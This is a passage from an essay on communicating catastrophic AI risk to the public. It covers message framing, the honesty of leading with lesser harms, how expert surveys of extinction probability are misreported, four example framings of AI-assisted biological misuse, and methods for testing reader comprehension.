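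Chong and Druckman's weighted sum helps predict when support for a policy will last after public attention shifts to another issue. Suppose a voter judges policies by their effect on catastrophe and on jobs, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The voter rates a law that makes suppliers screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences +2 on catastrophe and 0 on jobs, so support for it is +1. If a campaign about jobs raises the weight on jobs to 0.8, support falls to +0.4, although the voter still thinks screening prevents pandemics. Support for a halt to AI development that the voter rated +2 on both would stay at +2.

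This example probably exaggerates the loss, because the model assumes that attention to one consideration reduces the weight given to another. A campaign about jobs might make voters care more about AI in general, and experiments on individuals have found little sign that concern about one AI harm reduces concern about another. The useful part of the prediction is that support carries over when the new remedy also addresses the worry the campaign began with.

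This would explain why Engagious found support for testing and incident reporting even among people who didn't fear future disasters, since someone could want such general measures for many reasons. It also fits Roniger's finding that an article's tone affected support for a pause more than support for a federal agency. Bristow and colleagues also report that researchers who focus on present harms and those who focus on loss of control support many of the same policy proposals.

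The history of nuclear testing shows a risk of leading with present harm. In the 1950s and early 1960s, radioactive fallout alarmed many people, especially after scientists found strontium-90 in baby teeth. That alarm helped build support for the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The treaty addressed fallout, but the three countries moved their tests underground, and the world's stockpile of warheads kept growing for two more decades. Campaigners who had opposed fallout because they wanted to end the arms race got the limits on fallout they had asked for, but the arms race continued.

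A campaign that starts with jobs or children and hopes to reduce catastrophic risk therefore has to ask from the beginning for measures that address both. It can't count on supporters to stay for a second campaign about something else.

### Is it honest to lead with a lesser worry?

MIRI says that many people at other organizations agree with it in private but give the public a "watered-down version". If so, they do this because they think the milder version will achieve more. But a listener might reasonably want to know that a person talking about chatbots and homework is mainly afraid of human extinction.

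Leading with a lesser worry can be honest. An anti-smoking campaign can tell teenagers about bad breath and yellow teeth even if its organizers care mostly about cancer. The claims are true, quitting would solve the problem described, and nobody is surprised to learn that the organizers also want to prevent cancer. A campaign about AI can easily make true claims about lesser harms, but it takes more care to ensure that its proposals would solve the problems it describes and that its audience wouldn't be surprised to learn what else worries its organizers.

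The reason a campaigner gives the public has to be good enough to justify the request on its own. Suppose a campaigner who fears extinction asks parents to support safety testing for children's chatbots. The parents get what they were promised, and the campaigner's other motive doesn't harm them. But suppose the campaigner tells parents that limiting the computing power used to train AI would protect their children, knowing that existing chatbots would be just as harmful under the limit. Every statement about the harm to children could be accurate, but the campaigner would be misleading the parents about why they should support the limit.

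By that standard, Trippenbach and colleagues' plan can be honest. They published it under their own names, and they tell campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader governance, not as an isolated complaint. The plan could become dishonest if campaigners later leave out the argument for broader governance because the complaint is more popular without it.

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should not advocate cost-benefit analysis in public while privately lobbying governments to go further. One reason is respect for what other citizens want. The other is that people who suspect longtermists would impose heavy sacrifices if they gained power may shut them out of politics altogether. Longtermists can still try to persuade the public to value the future more. If each American became willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on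 refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

MacAskill's solution is to promote a weaker version of his view. He prefers to say that protecting future generations should be *a* key moral priority, because he is more confident of that than that it should be *the* key priority. Making a weaker claim because one is surer of it can be more honest than making a bold one, unlike the watering down that MIRI complains about, which uses a weaker claim to hide a bold one.

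Blunt messages can mislead too. A speaker who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent but borrows the title "Everyone Dies" to get attention is less honest than one who talks sincerely about cyberattacks.

### How the public appeals chose their words

Three appeals that attracted many prominent signatures show how the wording changed between 2023 and 2026.

| Appeal | Harm it names | What it asks for |
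|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | That governments and others treat the risk as a global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A range, from people losing their economic role to extinction | A ban on developing superintelligence, until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None in the request itself | American support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development |

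The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed hope that the 2023 statement would bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss publicly without seeming extreme. MIRI later wrote that it wanted to shatter that window rather than shift it.

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement is much closer to what MIRI wants because it calls for a ban, but signatories don't have to agree on the reason. The statement's introduction mentions extinction, dangers to national security, and the loss of freedom, dignity and control. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could sign because of jobs or civil liberties. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described a bipartisan coalition of more than 50,000 signatories. Listing many harms and one remedy avoids the problem of carry-over, because supporters agree to the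 remedy at the start.

"Pacing the Frontier" is the most cautious of the three. According to Willison (2026), 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it by early August, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked for "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, citing competitive pressure and accelerating progress as reasons for concern. An executive could sign it without promising to delay anything because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it is a request to prepare for coordination, not to change the speed of development now.

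That caution probably helped the organizers recruit people whose employers were still racing each other, but readers could easily miss it. Nolan explained in her Fortune article that the tools were for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary", but the headline said that AI workers wanted Washington's help building a "slowdown plan".

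## How can the risk be explained accurately to a lay reader?

An honest warning can still leave readers with a false picture of the danger if the writer doesn't know what readers already believe, or which of their mistakes would lead them to a bad decision. The engineer Granger Morgan, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues developed a way to find this out, described in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, which they use to predict what will happen and decide what to do.

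### The mental models approach

The method has five steps:

1. Specialists draw a diagram of the causes of the danger and the points where people could intervene.
2. Interviewers ask lay people open questions, such as "Tell me what you know about this", so that they don't suggest the answers.
3. A larger group fills in a questionnaire, which shows how common each belief is.
4. Writers draft a text that concentrates on the gaps and errors that matter to readers' decisions.
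5. Researchers test the draft on new readers and revise it.

The second step often needs only 20 to 30 people. If one person in ten holds a mistaken belief, the chance that it comes up at least once in 30 interviews is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. But 30 interviews are too few to show whether 5 or 25 percent of the public holds that belief, so the questionnaire follows.

An early application was to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Radon decays within days, and a contractor can usually stop more from building up, but some people in the interviews thought it contaminated a house permanently, presumably because they had heard how long nuclear waste lasts. Someone who thinks the contamination is permanent has little reason to test for it, so this mistake matters much more than not knowing radon's chemical symbol.

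The team wrote new brochures and compared them with one from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Readers of all the brochures remembered simple facts about equally well. But when asked what a homeowner could do about a high radon level, about four in ten readers of the agency's brochure didn't know, while nearly all readers of the new ones did.

### What nobody has yet asked about AI

No published study seems to apply all five steps to AI catastrophe, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) could help with the first step. It traces disasters to misaligned AI, harmful human use, organizational failure and competition, and lists factors that make each worse, such as an AI system's access to the outside world. A diagram for lay readers could start from these causes and factors.

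The second step is mostly missing. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared lay people with academic AI experts, but its rating scales can show only how dangerous people think AI is, not how they think the harm would happen. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars rather than lay people. The scholars thought that polarized stories, in which AI is either a threat or a cure for everything, mislead the public. They may be right, but the interviews only show what experts think the public believes.

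Surveys and focus groups have found a few misunderstandings. When Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain to explain AI in their own words, 25 percent thought it meant robots (*Scary Robots*, 2019). That was before ChatGPT, and the figure is probably lower now. Participants in Engagious' 2026 focus groups mentioned films about hostile machines, although the script had prompted them.

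Interviewers could look for several other beliefs that would lead people astray:

- AI would have to be conscious or hate humans to be dangerous.
- Engineers write each of an AI system's behaviors into its program, so they can simply delete the bad ones.
- Someone could always switch a dangerous system off.
- A chatbot that can explain how to make a weapon has done most of the work.
- A helpful technology must also be a safe one.

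The last of these has some support from other fields. *Perception Gaps* cites studies of several technologies in which people who saw more benefit tended to see less risk. Assuming that a more useful AI model is less risky could be a serious mistake, because the abilities that help a biologist could also help an attacker. The rest of the list is guesswork until someone conducts the interviews.

### What a 10 percent chance of extinction means

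A probability of extinction from AI is a degree of belief. Someone who puts it at 10 percent thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. When a doctor says that an operation has a 10 percent death rate, she can point to patients who have had it. Humanity has never built an AI system more capable than itself, so there are no past cases to count.

Researchers can test a forecaster's probabilities by collecting many predictions and checking whether about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent chance actually happen. This works for elections and product launches but not for extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Geoffrey Hinton described the problem fairly to the BBC in September 2026. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that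 "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10 percent within a decade did not seem unreasonable.

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, they asked these researchers how probable it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

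The median is the middle answer, and a minority of very high answers pulls the mean far above it. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the median, 5 percent, as the mean.

The survey's organizers repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new median as 10 percent and the mean as 18.3 percent. The 5 percent figure is therefore out of date, but it would be wrong to say that researchers' fears have doubled. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, and because people answer such questions in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10.

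Wording affects even specialists' estimates. Some researchers in the 2023 survey answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the general question. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so these answers are too imprecise for the difference between 5 and 10 percent to mean much.

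Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger on the chance that AI will kill everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He described the risk from existing models as low, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate is his own, not Anthropic's. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates from two other insiders in a note. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a similar figure from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey of more than 270 experts, but that figure is for a lesser disaster.

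| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None | None | 10% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
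| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses | 5 years | No further safeguards | 10% |

Three of the six rows give a figure of roughly 10 percent, but each figure measures something different. The MIT figure combines two very different events. One is $100 billion in damage, which is about ten times the damage the NotPetya malware caused in 2017, and the world recovered from NotPetya quickly.

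These details are easily lost in retelling. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's deadline correctly in the body, but the summary at the top gives it as "this decade". A 10 percent chance over ten years would mean only about a 4.4 percent chance by the end of 2030 if the risk were the same every year, and less if most of the danger came from later systems.

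The outcome an estimate refers to can also change when the estimate is repeated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes safety researcher Paul Christiano's figure of 46 percent among estimates of extinction risk, though it warns that definitions of "doom" vary. But in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, Christiano gave 46 percent as the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and 20 percent as the chance that most humans would die.

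Even professional forecasters make this kind of mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a critic complained, according to the forum discussion *Introducing LEAP*.

Readers can misunderstand an accurate number. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow means. Many thought it would rain for 30 percent of the day or over 30 percent of the area. New York was the only city where most people knew it means rain on three out of ten days like that one. A reader could similarly take "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, or that a tenth of experts expect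 extinction. "One in ten" doesn't help, because it makes people think of ten cases. It is clearer to say: "Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI will kill every human being within ten years. That is his personal judgement, not a measurement. He also thinks the risk from today's AI is low."

### Why words are not safer than numbers

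Replacing these numbers with a phrase, as a writer who distrusts them might, can leave the size of the risk unclear. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the near term, which one reader may take as 1 percent and another as 50 percent.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives numerical definitions for the probability terms in its reports. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed people sentences from the reports and asked what probabilities they thought the panel meant. Their answers were too close to 50 percent, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely than the panel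 intended, and "very unlikely" something more likely. Showing them the definitions helped only a little. A later study by the same group in 24 countries found the same problem, but people understood the terms better when the sentence itself included the numbers next to the words.

On the panel's scale, a 5 percent chance of extinction is "very unlikely". That is correct, but most readers would take it as a reason to stop worrying. "There is a chance that AI will kill everyone" is also correct at 5 percent, but it draws attention to the possibility that extinction happens. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. The safest course is to use both kinds of phrase and give a number, as in "unlikely, but not negligible: the middle answer among researchers was 10 percent".

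A plain sentence can be better than a term from a scale. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article says that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, then adds that it probably won't but the odds are worryingly high. Someone who agrees with Hubinger's estimate could accept both statements.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Campaigners may be able to admit how little anyone knows without losing much of their readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments on this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain, but reduced their trust in the number only slightly and their trust in the source hardly at all. Saying in words that the figure was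 uncertain reduced trust more.

That suggests a range is better than a vague disclaimer. But the experiments dealt with facts about the past and present, which official statisticians had measured fairly precisely. The middle 90 percent of researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0 to 70 percent. A reader who sees a range that wide may reasonably conclude that the experts don't know, and trusting the number less would then be a sign of understanding it.

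The climate panel also rates its confidence separately, based on how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. A writer on AI could do the same by giving the 10 percent estimate and adding that the evidence behind it is weak.

### Showing how experts disagree

A journalist who wants balance might interview Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate of the risk *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists as over 95 percent, and Yann LeCun, whose estimate it lists as below 0.01 percent. Readers would learn the two ends of the range but would probably imagine that the field is split into two equal camps. Telling them how many experts hold each view may not fully correct this. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. When he added a comment from one economist on each side, people were less able to distinguish the issues on which economists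 were nearly unanimous from those on which they were divided, even though they could still see the counts.

It is better to describe the whole distribution. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1, 10 and 25 percent, which don't show two separate camps. A lay reader could be told, "A quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1 percent or less, half put it at 10 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more."

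A writer should also say who answered the survey. According to Portfolio, the organizers invited 19,874 people, about 10 percent responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Answers can differ greatly between groups. When Kestin and Soares asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version of the same question, the mean answer before the talk was 50.5 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to learn about it.

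An accurate account would include both the researchers' even split on the pace of AI development and their general agreement on safety research. When they chose the pace they would be most optimistic about, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent chose no change and 34 percent chose slower, while 72 percent favored more safety research.

People who ask a chatbot instead of a journalist will get a misleading impression of agreement. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models. The middle 90 percent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, and the researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models' training data probably included published expert surveys, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The models also named loss of control as the main cause in 88 percent of answers and malicious use in almost none. Someone who relied on those answers could easily conclude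 that misuse is not worth worrying about, but the question was about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### One danger in four versions

The choices become clearer with an example. All four texts below draw on the same facts about AI and biological misuse:

- In a British government study, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.
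- In a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, few beginners finished the main tasks, with or without AI.
- Newer AI agents match trained biologists on some routine computer work.
- Anthropic judged in June 2026 that one of its models could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.
- Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons, according to NDTV.
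- A contagious disease can keep spreading after the attackers stop. RAND's researchers thought one could conceivably cause extinction, but only with great difficulty, because some people would isolate themselves.

Here is the extinction version:

> AI could help end the human race. Ordinary people who use it are almost five times as likely as those who don't to come up with a workable plan for recreating a virus, and the newest systems already match trained biologists at some tasks. Researchers at RAND found that engineered diseases could plausibly kill everyone on Earth. The world must stop building more powerful AI until we know it is safe.

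Every factual claim has a source, but the paragraph leaves out the laboratory trial and RAND's view that extinction would be extremely difficult. Readers will probably infer that a plan is most of the work and that a virus built from such a plan could kill everyone. They may also think that a halt would remove the danger, even though a halt would leave existing models in use.

The second version leads with large-scale harm:

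> Terrorists could use AI to start a pandemic that kills millions. Anthropic says one of its models could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A contagious disease can keep spreading even after the police catch the people who released it. Governments should keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them and prepare now for the next pandemic.

This wording is closer to the evidence on severity. But it includes only the most alarming judgement about what AI can do, and readers may not notice that "if it had no safeguards" describes a model the public can't use. "Terrorists" suggests a small, poorly equipped group, whereas Anthropic was writing about groups with money and skill. The wording also leaves out the possibility of a worse outcome.

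The third version treats the danger as a present harm:

> People are already trying to use AI to make biological weapons. Anthropic and Google have reported attempts. AI makes it far easier for someone with no training to write a workable plan, but companies largely decide for themselves how carefully to check. They should have to report every attempt and let independent experts test their safeguards.

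A hurried reader could conclude that somebody has made such a weapon with AI. NDTV gives no details, so the attempts might have been anything from idle questions to serious projects. The paragraph omits how many people an attack could kill. It also makes the problem sound like one of careless companies, which leaves out models that anyone can download and run without supervision.

A fourth version can state the mechanism, the evidence, the severity, the uncertainty and a response:

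> AI could help people start an epidemic on purpose. It can help them plan and solve problems, but someone still has to produce the disease in a laboratory and release it. The evidence on how much AI helps is mixed. In one study, people without training were much more likely to write a workable plan if they had AI. In another, beginners tried the laboratory work, and few succeeded, whether or not they had AI from 2025. That study was too small to rule out a real benefit, and today's AI is better. Skilled people may also get more help than beginners. An epidemic could kill millions of people. Killing everyone would be much harder because some people would isolate themselves, but experts can't rule it out. Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with AI's help, and nobody can calculate how likely that is. A law could make an attack harder by requiring companies that sell DNA to check their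 customers and orders. Vaccines and early detection would limit the damage, and would also help against natural diseases. You can ask your representative to support these measures.

The last paragraph gives readers a response that could work and something they can do, which fear appeals usually need. The text is still a frame because it puts misuse first and recommends measures that would not help against an AI system that escapes its developer. It is also more than twice as long as the others. Nobody has tested any of the four, and the fourth may well arouse less concern than the first.

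### Explaining a pathway without giving instructions

The fourth version describes what attackers would have to achieve, but not how. Sienicki and Sienicki follow a similar rule in their analysis, which they call "deliberately non-operational". It covers the conditions that make a disaster possible and leaves out procedures for causing one.

A writer explaining the risk of a biological attack can say that laboratory work is difficult because it takes practice, without naming a suitable organism, explaining a technique, describing beginners' mistakes or identifying suppliers that don't check orders. Those details wouldn't help a voter decide whether to support a law on DNA orders. The writer should remove any detail that would save an attacker time if the explanation is no harder to follow without it.

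Even a detail that is already public may be unsafe to include, because gathering scattered facts in one place can help an attacker. Writers without training in biology may also fail to recognize a dangerous detail, so a biosecurity specialist should read the text before publication.

### Testing whether readers understood

A writer can start with a small test by asking a few people to read the draft aloud and say what they think each sentence means, then revising whatever they misunderstand. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, tested its questionnaire in a similar way. Six experts in research, policy and industry explained their reasoning as they filled it in, and the team revised its definitions of severity as a result. Writing for lay readers needs this kind of check at least as much as a questionnaire for experts does.

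The next test needs a larger group and fixed questions. For the fourth version, they could include these:

| Question | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|
| In your own words, how could AI contribute to an epidemic? | AI would make and release the disease by itself |
| What would attackers still have to do after AI had helped them write a plan? | The plan is most of the work |
| Is there a known case of someone starting an epidemic with AI's help? | It has already happened |
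| What did the laboratory study find, and what could it not rule out? | It proved that AI is harmless, or that it is dangerous |
| Which would be harder, killing millions of people or killing everyone? Why? | The two are about equally difficult |
| How likely is such an attack? | Experts have calculated a figure |
| How would checking DNA orders help? Would it also stop an AI system from attacking a power grid? | One measure deals with every danger from AI |
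| If nobody carries out such an attack in the next ten years, was the warning wrong? | A possible event is a predicted one |

Open-ended questions should come before multiple-choice ones, because the answer choices can teach people what to say. Two people should score the open-ended answers separately, without knowing which text each reader saw. The researchers should also decide beforehand how many correct answers is good enough.

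Some readers will know the answers already, so the researchers also need a control group. If they rewrote all four versions to the same length and assigned people to them at random, they would see whether the extinction version leads more readers to think that a plan is most of the work.

When a text gives a probability, the writer should also ask readers what it means. For "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone," the choices could be that AI will kill one person in ten, that one expert in ten expects extinction, or that someone thinks extinction is unlikely but possible. If many readers choose one of the first two, the writer should rewrite the sentence, even though its number is correct.
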